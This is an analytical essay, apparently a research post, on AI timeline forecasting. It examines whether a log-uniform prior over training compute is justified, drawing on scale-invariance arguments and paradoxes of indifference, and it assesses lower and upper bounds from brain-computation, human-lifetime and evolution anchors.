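The gap narrows when the forecaster thinks success within the range is unlikely. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within the twenty OOMs, the unknown-chance model would give 0.55% to the first and 0.45% to the last, which is nearly even. But forecasters who use a log-uniform prior are normally confident that the upper bound is enough, and that is when the prior and the unknown-chance model differ most.

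Someone who accepts Davidson's model of research can still arrive at a log-uniform prior by replacing his second assumption. The new assumption is that AGI requires a fixed but unknown level of technology, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between two limits on a logarithmic scale. Since A is proportional to a power of K, the compute needed to reach that level is also log-uniform. Measuring compute in OOMs makes sense because each percentage rise in K brings equal progress, but spreading probability evenly over those OOMs also requires a belief that the target lies within a limited range.

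## Scale invariance, and the choice of the quantity to spread evenly

Statisticians have a more formal argument for the log-uniform prior, and it needs no assumptions about AI research. They argue that someone who knows nothing about the size of a quantity should hold the same beliefs whichever unit they measure it in. A prior with this property is called scale-invariant, and the log-uniform prior is the only one that has it.

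### The argument from Jeffreys and Jaynes

In the 1930s, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed that someone who knows only that a quantity is positive should give it a probability density proportional to one divided by the quantity. He wanted a rule that would give consistent results for a quantity and its powers. For example, some methods of measuring the electron's charge give the charge e, while others give e², and two physicists who know equally little shouldn't disagree because they chose different methods. Jeffreys's rule avoids this disagreement because a density proportional to 1/e for the charge implies a density proportional to 1/e² for its square, which is the density the rule assigns to the square directly.

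Jeffreys also considered densities proportional to other powers of v. If the density is proportional to v^n with n above −1, the total weight below any value a is finite and the weight above it is infinite, so a supposedly ignorant person would be certain that v exceeds a, however large a is. If n is below −1, they would be certain that v is smaller than a. Only n = −1 puts infinite weight on both sides and so favors neither. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, call this argument indefensible because it treats infinite weights as if they were probabilities. They also point out that Jeffreys's rule keeps its form only under powers, not under every change of variable that keeps a quantity positive. They think a physicist can accept this limit, because the square of a charge has a meaningful unit and its arctangent does not.

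The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the same formula from a change of units. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he imagined two observers who want to estimate how often a random event happens, using watches that run at different speeds. Neither knows anything about the time scale of the process. Jaynes argued that their priors must therefore be the same function, even though they will write down different numbers for the same rate.

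The derivation takes three steps. Suppose one forecaster measures the compute requirement C in FLOP and assigns it the density f(C). Another uses a unit q times smaller, so the same requirement is C′ = qC, and assigns it the density g(C′).

1. They are describing the same events, so f(C) dC = g(C′) dC′. Since dC′ = q dC, this means f(C) = q g(qC).
2. They are equally ignorant, so f and g are the same function, and f(C) = q f(qC).
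3. Setting C = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q. As q can be any positive number, f(C) is proportional to 1/C.

A requirement between 1 and 10 FLOP must be exactly as likely as one between 1 and 10 petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP), because each forecaster sees only the numbers 1 and 10. The same is true of every other order of magnitude.

### What happens when the forecaster adds bounds

Without bounds on C, a density proportional to 1/C is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call such a prior improper. They often use one anyway, since a few observations can be enough to turn it into a proper distribution. That doesn't work for C, because the only observations are training runs that failed to produce TAI, which rule out the OOMs below current compute but leave infinitely many above it.

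Jeffreys's prior gives every finite range a probability of zero, which he accepted because he did not take zero probability to mean impossibility. That doesn't help someone who wants to forecast a date. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* takes a more practical approach and treats the improper prior as the limit of a proper one that extends several OOMs around the values of interest. Jaynes held a similar view. He conceded that a change of scale from an atom to a galaxy always changes a real problem, so people always know something about scale, but he held that the scale-invariance argument still applies within the range where they are ignorant.

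For C, that range runs from L to U, and these bounds reintroduce the absolute scale that the derivation excluded. Scaling the whole distribution up by a factor of ten shifts its range from 10^21–10^41 FLOP to 10^22–10^42 FLOP. A change of units is harmless only if the forecasters also convert their bounds.

If forecasters convert the bounds along with the units, the change of units no longer favours the log-uniform prior over its rivals. A prior uniform in C favours the top order of magnitude just as heavily in petaFLOP as in FLOP. A bell curve centred halfway between the bounds also gives the same probabilities after the conversion. Scale invariance singles out 1/C only if a forecaster first imagines having no bounds, adopts the scale-invariant density, and then truncates it.

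Jaynes had a justification for doing things in that order. His principle of maximum entropy selects the distribution that adds the least to the information given. For a continuous quantity, "the least" is measured relative to a baseline density, and Jaynes used the scale-invariant density as the baseline for a quantity of unknown scale. If the only information is that C lies between L and U, the result is the baseline, cut off at the bounds and rescaled to integrate to one. This is the log-uniform prior if the baseline is 1/C, and the prior uniform in C if the baseline is flat. The shape of the prior therefore depends entirely on the baseline, and the argument for using 1/C is the story about the two watches.

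### Not knowing the unit and not knowing the size

Jaynes says the two observers are in the same state of knowledge. The philosopher John Norton replies in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) that this "is wrong". If one observer measures a time in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the number of minutes will be a sixtieth of the number of seconds. They know very little else, but this is enough to make their positions different. Jaynes therefore needs the further assumption that the difference doesn't matter. Norton allows that this assumption is plausible, but with it the argument no longer rests on ignorance alone.

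The gap is wider for training compute. Forecasters know what a FLOP is. A modern AI chip performs around 10^15 of them a second, so it would take about 12 days to perform 10^21 FLOP and about 3 × 10^18 years to perform 10^41. Someone who knows this may have no idea whether C is closer to 10^21 or 10^41 FLOP, but they do know the scale on which they are measuring it.

Jaynes's rule applies to a positive quantity only if it is a scale parameter, meaning that it stretches or shrinks the distribution of the data without otherwise changing it. C arguably qualifies, since whether a training run of x FLOP succeeds depends only on the ratio of x to C. However, this shows only that the choice of unit doesn't affect how a forecaster interprets a failed run, not that, before any runs, a requirement of around 10^25 FLOP was as plausible as one of around 10^35.

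Norton accepts invariance arguments only when two descriptions are perfectly symmetric. In his example, a glass contains wine and water, and the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water then lies in the same range, and swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns each description into the other. The prior must therefore be the same for both ratios. A density proportional to 1/x meets this condition, but so do many others.

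The closest equivalent for C is to replace it with LU/C, which reverses the range, so that 10^22 FLOP swaps with 10^40 and 10^31 stays where it is. Nothing about AI suggests that C and LU/C should be treated alike. Even if they should, the condition would require only that the prior be symmetric around the middle exponent. This would support a median of 10^31 FLOP, as in the rule of thumb about guessing the middle, but not a probability of 5% for every OOM.

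The symmetry therefore has to come from a claim about AI research, such as Davidson's assumption that each doubling of compute brings the same amount of progress. That assumption may well be right, but someone who relies on it is no longer arguing from ignorance.

### The paradoxes of indifference

The older and more general objection concerns the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities we have no reason to distinguish should get equal probability. Joseph Bertrand showed at the end of the nineteenth century that the resulting probabilities can depend on how the possibilities are described. In his best-known puzzle, a stick thrown at random across a circle marks out a chord, and the problem is to find the chance that this chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The chance is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3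 if its endpoints are uniform along the circumference, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the circle's area.

Bas van Fraassen (1989), in the chapter *Indifference*, uses a simpler case. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm. Spreading probability evenly over edge lengths from 0 to 2 cm gives 1/2. But a cube with a 1 cm edge has a face of 1 cm² and a volume of 1 cm³, so we could also spread probability evenly over face areas from 0 to 4 cm² or volumes from 0 to 8 cm³. For the same probability, area gives 1/4 and volume gives 1/8.

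A common response is that the question is badly posed until someone specifies which quantity to treat as uniform. Van Fraassen points out that this gives up the principle of indifference, which was meant to supply such missing information.

The log-uniform prior solves the cube problem, provided the edge length has a minimum above zero. If the edges run from 1 to 3 cm, the probability that one is shorter than 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or 63%. In terms of face area, the range is 1 to 9 cm², and the probability that a face is smaller than 4 cm² is log 4/log 9, again 63%. Volume gives the same answer. Squaring or cubing a quantity multiplies its logarithm by two or three, and the multiplier cancels in the ratio.

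The log-uniform prior gives inconsistent answers on another version of the wine and water problem, as Peter Milne showed. A glass holds 10 cc of liquid, with at least 1 cc each of wine and water. A log-uniform prior over the proportion of water gives a 27% chance that at least half of the liquid is water, while a log-uniform prior over the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. The answers differ because converting the ratio to the proportion involves adding the wine and water together, and addition does not preserve a log-uniform distribution.

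Jaynes later admitted that he had no solution to problems like this, in which so much is unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the invariances. Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. In his alternative, a completely ignorant person believes every claim that could be either true or false to the same degree, even when one claim implies another. They would believe that C lies in the bottom OOM as strongly as they believe that it lies in the bottom ten OOMs. This avoids the paradoxes, but it can't be used to make a forecast. On Norton's account, equal probabilities make sense only for someone who knows enough to say which division of the possibilities is right.

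### Changing the variable in the compute forecast

For training compute, many of the quantities that a forecaster might use in place of C give the same prior. At a fixed price per FLOP, a log-uniform prior over compute is also log-uniform over dollars, and the same goes for chip-hours or electricity. Model size and the amount of training data also give the same prior if they grow as powers of compute. For example, if the best number of parameters rises as the square root of C, twenty OOMs of compute correspond to ten OOMs of parameters. Each OOM of parameters then has a 10% probability instead of 5%, and every statement about C keeps its probability.

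If the compute of the largest training runs grows by the same factor every year, an even spread over the exponent is also an even spread over the year in which those runs reach C. If growth speeds up or slows down, an even spread over one is not even over the other.

Log-uniform priors on the parts of a sum do not give a log-uniform prior on the total. Suppose that TAI needs two separate stages of training, perhaps one on text and another by trial and error, and that a forecaster puts an independent log-uniform prior from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP on each. The total is close to the compute used by the larger stage, so it stays below 10^31 FLOP only if both stages do. The probability of that is about 25%, compared with 50% if the forecaster applied the same prior directly to the total.

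#### Evenness in loss

A more serious conflict arises for someone who spreads probability evenly over a power of C, instead of over its logarithm. If the quantity is C^a and the bounds are 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, the share of the probability in the lower ten OOMs is

1 / (1 + 10^(10a)).

Setting a = 1 makes the prior uniform in C. As a approaches zero, the share approaches 50% and the prior becomes log-uniform. When a is negative, most of the probability is in the lower half.

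A language model's loss is a realistic example. It measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Part of the loss is irreducible, because no model could predict a text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss, falls roughly as a power of training compute. OpenAI researchers reported an exponent of about −0.05 in 2020. With that exponent, each OOM of compute removes about 11% of the remaining reducible loss, and twenty OOMs cut it to a tenth.

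Suppose a forecaster thinks TAI will arrive when the reducible loss falls to some unknown level, and spreads probability evenly over the possible levels. If the reducible loss is 100 points at 10^21 FLOP, it is 31.6 points at 10^31 FLOP and 10 points at 10^41. The lower ten OOMs therefore cover 68.4 of the 90 points, or 76% of the probability. The bottom OOM gets 12% and the top one gets 1.4%. The median requirement is about 10^26.2 FLOP, almost five OOMs below that of the log-uniform prior.

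The same forecaster could restore agreement by spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the loss, so that each halving of the loss received the same probability. But the forecaster has no obvious need to do this, because loss varies only tenfold across the whole range, and when a quantity varies so little, people normally compare its values by their differences rather than their ratios.

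Other choices have the opposite effect. For example, Davidson mentioned the alternative of counting absolute increases in AI technology instead of percentage increases. In his model, technology might grow as the square root of compute. Spreading probability evenly over the level of technology would then give the lower ten OOMs a probability of only 0.001%.

#### Evenness in the logarithm of the exponent

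A prior can also be uniform over the logarithm of a logarithm. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) uses such a prior for the probability that intelligent life arises on a suitable planet. A log-uniform prior over that probability needs a lower bound, and physics seems to allow values as low as one in 10^(10^122). With a bound that low, the chance of other intelligent life in the observable universe is around 10^−122, and no evidence could ever persuade someone who holds the prior that such life exists. Lacki instead reasoned that intelligence might depend on N independent conditions, each with a one-in-two chance of holding, which makes its probability 2^−N. Optimists think N is a handful and pessimists think it runs into the thousands, so he spread probability evenly over log N. With a lower limit taken from the number of possible genomes,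 this gives an 18% chance that the observable universe contains other intelligent life.

The equivalent for compute is an even spread over log log C. The exponent runs from 21 to 41, and its value at the end of the lower ten OOMs is 31, so their share is

log(31/21) / log(41/21) = 58%.

The share depends on the unit of compute, though not on the base of the logarithm. In petaFLOP, the bounds are 10^6 and 10^26, and the share becomes log(16/6)/log(26/6), or 67%. In petaFLOP/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each), which AI researchers have also used to measure training compute, the share is 78%. In units of 10^21 FLOP, the lower bound is 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the prior is no longer a probability distribution. Lacki didn't have this problem because a probability has no unit.

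| Quantity spread evenly from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP | Probability in the lower ten OOMs | Median requirement |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.00000001% | 5 × 10^40 FLOP |
| Level of technology, if it grows as √C | 0.001% | 2.5 × 10^40 FLOP |
| log C | 50% | 10^31 FLOP |
| log log C, counted in FLOP | 58% | 10^29.3 FLOP |
| log log C, counted in petaFLOP | 67% | 10^27.5 FLOP |
| Reducible loss, falling as C^−0.05 | 76% | 10^26.2 FLOP |

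### The case for keeping log C

The double logarithm is easier to reject, because its forecast depends on the unit of compute. Switching from FLOP to petaFLOP adds no information about AI, yet it lowers the median by almost two OOMs. Nobody can perform half an operation, but that doesn't make one FLOP the natural unit, since a single multiplication involves many switching events in a chip and one could just as well count those.

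Lacki's reason for the double logarithm doesn't apply here either. Suppose each condition for TAI doubles the compute required, starting from a single FLOP. A requirement of 10^21 FLOP then corresponds to about 70 conditions, and one of 10^41 to about 136. The number of conditions is therefore uncertain by less than a factor of two, whereas Lacki's argument requires an uncertainty of several OOMs. The double logarithm makes more sense for enormously wider ranges, as the defender of the rule of thumb conceded.

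Loss is a harder case, because a threshold in loss is a coherent idea. But the result of spreading probability evenly over loss depends on the exponent. If reducible loss fell as C^−0.02, the lower ten OOMs of compute would get 61% of the probability, and with C^−0.1 they would get 91%. The exponent is specific to a particular kind of model and training data, and researchers measured it over far fewer than twenty OOMs. C, however, covers any method that works, including something like a rerun of evolution, which has no text-prediction loss.

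The best argument for spreading probability evenly over log C is that it doesn't require choosing among compute, dollars, parameters and data, or estimating the powers that connect them. Most of the quantities that AI developers plan with are related by multiplication and powers, and the log-uniform distribution is the only one that keeps its form under those operations, so it is a reasonable convention. It also falls between the alternatives that favour high requirements and those that favour low ones, but this is weak support because a different list of alternatives would have a different middle.

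The log-uniform prior suits a forecaster who thinks that ratios of compute matter more than differences and has no further view about what TAI requires, so it is not a neutral description of knowing nothing. Someone who believes that TAI requires loss to fall below some threshold has a reason to abandon this prior. If loss scales with compute to the power −0.05, they should expect a requirement closer to 10^26 FLOP than to 10^31, which would make their forecast earlier.

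## The lower bound: computation in a brain and a human lifetime

Davidson's lower bound of 10^21 FLOP is based on an estimate of how fast a computer must be to do what a human brain does. The estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts. Multiplying Carlsmith's central figure by two weeks gives Davidson's bound. Multiplying it by thirty years gives lifetime compute, about 10^24 FLOP, which people sometimes also treat as a lower bound.

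### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can, given the right software. He is not asking for the minimum, and he explains the difference with an analogy in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). Someone who wants to build a brick bridge can count the bricks in an old one. If it has 100,000, then that many is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

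Carlsmith gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells. A brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between them. He thinks a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals reach synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, modelling their effects takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling whether each neuron fires takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range. He thinks that the computation for learning plausibly fits within this range, and that other processes, such as slower chemical signalling, add little to the total.

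His other methods are rougher. One starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, at least approximately, and scales up to the whole brain. Another uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to work out how much ordinary computing the brain's 20 watts could power. The last compares how fast brains and computers move information.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
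|---|---|---|
| Signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, from Hans Moravec's estimate | 10^9 calculations a second to detect edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | An image classifier handling ten pictures a second (10^10 FLOP/s) | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
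| Energy limit | 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Comparison with one graphics chip | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He warns that the science is far from settled. For example, the visual cortex figures depend on a guess at how much of its capacity the cortex uses to classify images. The energy limit also might not hold, because the brain's operations may not resemble a computer's.

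### From a rate to a total

A computer fast enough to run a brain-like system may be far too slow to train one. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP per picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train. To convert his estimate of the brain's computation per second into a training requirement, a forecaster has to decide how long the system must run.

Davidson uses two durations. Two weeks is about 10^6 seconds and thirty years is about 10^9, so

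brain debugging compute = 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^6 s = 10^21 FLOP

lifetime compute = 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

Only the first is meant as a lower bound. Davidson assumes the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, so he assigns no probability to AGI arriving before development compute is enough for the two weeks of debugging.

A child's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP while the child becomes generally intelligent, and AI researchers might need more or less than that to get the same result. Davidson turns this into the hypothesis that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time the largest training run reaches 10^24 FLOP. He considers this hypothesis aggressive and doesn't literally believe it. A log-uniform prior starting at 10^24 FLOP would rule out every lower requirement, even though under this hypothesis the true requirement is as likely to be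 below that figure as above it.

The difference mattered in 2020. GPT-3's training run used about 300 times brain debugging compute, but only about a third of lifetime compute.

### Why Cotra multiplied a lifetime by a thousand

Cotra also starts from 10^24 FLOP, and she multiplies it by a thousand mainly because neural networks need so much experience. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota trained on about 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar on about 10,000. Training a system that ran at the brain's speed would take 10^26 FLOP if it needed as much experience as GPT-3, and 10^28 if it needed as much as AlphaStar. Cotra's median of 10^27 is halfway between these in orders of magnitude, although she calls her choice somewhat arbitrary.

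She had three further reasons. First, larger models also need more data, so a model that takes ten times as much compute to run takes about a hundred times as much to train. Second, Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies typically took one to three OOMs more energy to run, but three to five OOMs more to manufacture. Cotra thought training was more like manufacturing. Third, babies may be born with some understanding of faces, language and how objects behave, which developers would have to supply through trial and error or extra training.

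Even after this shift, she gave the lifetime hypothesis a weight of only about 5%. She saw two main ways it could be true and thought both unlikely. One is that a model that runs on thousands of times less computation than a brain would be enough, and could learn from examples only seconds long. The other is that researchers would find a way, within a few years, for a large model to learn from vastly less data. The hypothesis also implied a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough to train TAI, which was hard to reconcile with the fact that TAI did not exist.

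### Whether the shift counts inefficiency twice

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for a much lower figure in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He assumed for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that people will be able to understand it but have not yet found it. On that assumption, the amount of data GPT-3 needed is no evidence of how much the brain's algorithm needs. We also can't infer much from the failure of rich companies to build TAI, since they couldn't run an algorithm that nobody knew.

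Byrnes also thought that Cotra's comparison with manufacturing counted the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's figure already includes the inefficiency of imitating neurons on silicon. At about 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a computer performing 10^15 FLOP/s uses 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times as much power as a brain. Multiplying by another thousand because human artefacts are generally inefficient would bring this to 200 megawatts.

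He expected the right multiplier to be well below one. For example, thirty neurons might be wired in a loop to produce a regular rhythm. A computer could simulate all thirty and their connections, or it could calculate a sine wave with one line of code. Once programmers understand what a circuit does, they can usually get the same result with less computation.

The double-counting argument works against the comparison with manufacturing, but it doesn't answer Cotra's main reason. Carlsmith's conversion from neurons to FLOP doesn't account for the hundred lifetimes of text that GPT-3 needed. That gap closes only if researchers find a much more efficient way to learn. If C means the requirement with 2020 algorithms, such a discovery would count as algorithmic progress and wouldn't change C. Byrnes's argument therefore supports the claim that effective compute could jump more than it supports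 a low requirement with 2020 algorithms.

### What a lifetime leaves out

A newborn brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, which the lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP does not include. If researchers had to repeat much of that search, lifetime compute would be only a small part of the total compute required.

The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have written into the brain directly. The genome holds 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10^9 bits, which is too little to specify each of the brain's at least 10^14 synapses, so most of the detail has to come from growth and learning. But a short set of instructions can still take a lot of computation to find, just as a ten-digit safe combination fits on a scrap of paper but may take ten billion attempts to guess.

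This objection implies that C is higher than lifetime compute, so it counts against 10^24 FLOP as a central estimate but not as a lower bound. The lower bound could be too high if AI needs less computation than a brain, and Carlsmith's bridge analogy easily allows for this. The same possibility also challenges brain debugging compute as a lower bound, since Davidson assumes that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain.

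In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes treated the brain's computation as an upper bound on what AGI needs to run, and thought it 75% likely that one high-end gaming computer would be enough. He lowered Carlsmith's figure to 10^14 FLOP/s and called even this very conservative. Two weeks at that rate comes to 10^20 FLOP and thirty years to 10^23, less than training GPT-3 took.

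### How far Carlsmith's range moves the bound

The choice of duration matters less than the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does. Testing the first AGI for a year instead of two weeks would raise the lower bound by 1.4 OOMs. Byrnes points out that the cleverest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, which could justify counting a shorter lifetime, but halving its length lowers the total by only 0.3 OOMs. Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain covers four OOMs, and he gives a chance of less than 10% that the true requirement is more than four OOMs above the top of that range.

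| FLOP/s to match a brain | Two weeks (debugging) | Thirty years (lifetime) | Median of a log-uniform prior from the debugging figure to 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^19 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
| 10^15 | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |
| 10^17 | 10^23 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^32 FLOP |
| 10^21 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP |

GPT-3 had already passed the debugging figure in the first three rows by 2020, and a lower bound has almost no effect on the forecast once compute has passed it. The last row would have made a large difference, because someone who took 10^27 FLOP as the floor in 2020 would have given AGI no chance until compute had grown by another three and a half OOMs. A forecaster could avoid an all-or-nothing floor by averaging several log-uniform priors with different lower bounds, weighted by how plausible each brain estimate seems.

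### The 2025 exchange about cheap lifetimes

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) again predicted that a new kind of AI would need very little compute. He guessed that something like one gaming graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch. A chip performing 10^14 FLOP/s would do about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, which is close to Davidson's lower bound.

One commenter argued that if language models don't lead to AGI, there is no compelling reason to expect a better approach within five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's algorithm. Another replied that a human lifetime of training compute, perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, had only recently become cheap. The second commenter estimated that it cost about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 five years later, so researchers could afford many experiments at that scale and much larger training runs. At Cotra's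 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the same computation would have cost $3 million.

The next question was why AGI should need about one lifetime of compute rather than something closer, on a logarithmic scale, to the amount evolution used. The commenter gave some weight to both, but less to evolution because it seemed so inefficient. The other participant replied that evolution also had far more data than one person gets. By the end they barely disagreed. The commenter put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if progress with language models stalled, and didn't think cheap compute could justify more than about 25% without the success of language models.

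Cheap compute lets researchers make more attempts. A budget of $100 million pays for 500 lifetimes of training at $200,000 each, enough to try many unfamiliar algorithms. A log-uniform prior over C doesn't account for the number of attempts, because it depends only on the size of the largest run. A forecaster who finds the commenter's argument convincing has to allow separately for the discovery of a much more efficient algorithm.

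### What happened when training runs passed a lifetime

Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2022, and the largest training runs since then have used much more. None of these systems has been transformative yet, although the most recent have had little time to be. This is good evidence that a lifetime's computation was not enough with the methods of the early 2020s. It is much weaker evidence against Cotra's lifetime hypothesis, because her median was a thousand times higher than a lifetime's computation.

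A training run can also match a lifetime's total computation but distribute it very differently. GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP on text that would take a person 10^11 seconds to read, or about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second of experience. That is some 300 times less than Carlsmith's figure for the brain, spread over far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. GPT-3's failure to become AGI is therefore only weak evidence about what a brain-sized system could learn in thirty years with an algorithm as efficient as a child's.

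How much a forecast should change after training runs pass 10^24 FLOP depends on how the forecast used that figure. One version of Davidson's repeated-trials framework starts in 1956 and gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time training compute reaches lifetime compute. The absence of AGI in 2020 therefore counts against this version's early optimism, and its probability of AGI by 2036 is only 12%. The version anchored to evolution, which starts from brain debugging compute and is less optimistic about each increase in compute, gives about 17%. Under Davidson's log-uniform prior with its 20% tail, passing 10^24 FLOP without success instead raises the probability of each remaining OOM to about 4.5%.

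## The upper bound: computation in the history of evolution

Davidson's upper bound of 10^41 FLOP is Cotra's estimate of the computation that evolution used. Natural selection began with very simple nervous systems and produced human intelligence, so a search on that scale has worked at least once. The size of that search is much harder to establish, and published figures range from about 10^37 to 10^60 FLOP, partly because they are estimates of different quantities.

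### Cotra's calculation

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at any moment and by the computation in each animal's nervous system:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

Time is the best known of these factors. Almost all animals have neurons, and the animal kingdom split from its relatives about 600 million years (2 × 10^16 seconds) ago. Cotra also mentions a billion years (3 × 10^16 seconds), but the difference hardly matters here.

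For the other two factors, Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that each worm performs 10,000 FLOP/s. Counting worms rather than apes is reasonable because 10^21 worms together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, slightly more than all seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, and because there were no humans for most of evolutionary history.

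The computation per animal is the least certain factor. Carlsmith allowed between 100 and a million FLOP/s to model whether one neuron fires. The worm has 302 neurons, so his range gives 3 × 10^4 to 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, all above Cotra's figure. Today's population is uncertain by two OOMs, and the estimate assumes that the population was similar hundreds of millions of years ago.

The commenters who debated the middle exponent used 10^43 FLOP. Cotra's formula gives that number for 10^22 animals at 10^5 FLOP/s each, so their figure is compatible with hers given how rough the inputs are.

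### The cost of a world to evolve in

Rerunning evolution would require simulating the environment that neurons respond to, as well as the neurons themselves. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) argued that Cotra left out the computation needed for the environment and that her estimate could be too low by many orders of magnitude. Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated environment would have to be. It might resemble the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer with about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or a whole planet simulated as finely as meteorologists simulate the atmosphere.

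In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation such hardware would perform if it ran for the whole of evolution. The Minecraft computer would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP and an atmospheric supercomputer 4 × 10^29 FLOP, both negligible next to 10^41. If anything, the second figure is too high, because that supercomputer runs faster than real time, simulating a day of weather in 25 minutes.

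However, one Minecraft computer simulates only a small area in any detail. Suppose the environment got as much computation as Cotra gives the animals, 10^25 FLOP/s. That would give every 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface the equivalent of four Minecraft computers. This would double the total, an increase of only 0.3 OOMs. But if every worm needed its own Minecraft computer, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The size of Sempere's correction therefore depends on whether the detail has to grow with the area of the world or with the number of animals.

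Cotra expected a rerun of evolution to use most of its computation on the animals rather than their environment. In existing work on video games, running the player takes about as much computation as running the game, and she saw no reason for the game's share to grow. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report in 2022, was less sure. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary of her review, a rerun would also need simulated bodies to connect the brains to the world, and the simulation could take a significant fraction of the total computation. She did not estimate the fraction.

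The largest figure comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. Natural selection changes DNA, and it does so through the success or failure of whole organisms. The blogger therefore saw no reason to count the computation in neurons but not what happens in the heart, the gut or the outside world, and proposed simulating every atom:

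10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP,

at one FLOP per atom per second. The post itself gives 10^70, which does not follow from its own factors, and Ahuja and Schmidt use the corrected figure.

One FLOP per atom per second is also far too little, as the blogger acknowledged. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10^−15 seconds, so even one FLOP per atom per step would bring the total to 10^75 FLOP. But the blogger simply assumed that evolution has to be simulated atom by atom to produce intelligence. Engineers can give simulated animals legs to run away from predators without modelling the atoms in each leg.

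### Estimates from the Earth's energy budget

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked at Epoch AI, derived an upper bound from the energy the Earth absorbs from the Sun, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, instead of counting animals. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, takes at least 3 × 10^−23 joules. The absorbed sunlight is therefore enough to erase at most about 10^47 bits a year.

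Ahuja and Schmidt list the reductions he then made:

- 2 OOMs because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, where erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, as *Bits per Joule* confirms
- 2 to 3 OOMs because each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures
- 4 to 5 OOMs because real physical systems are much less efficient than the limit
- 2 to 3 OOMs because most of the energy did nothing for evolution.

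Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The total ranges from 10^43 with all his reductions at their largest to 10^46 with all at their smallest. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective attributes 10^45 to Cotra, but her figure was 10^41.

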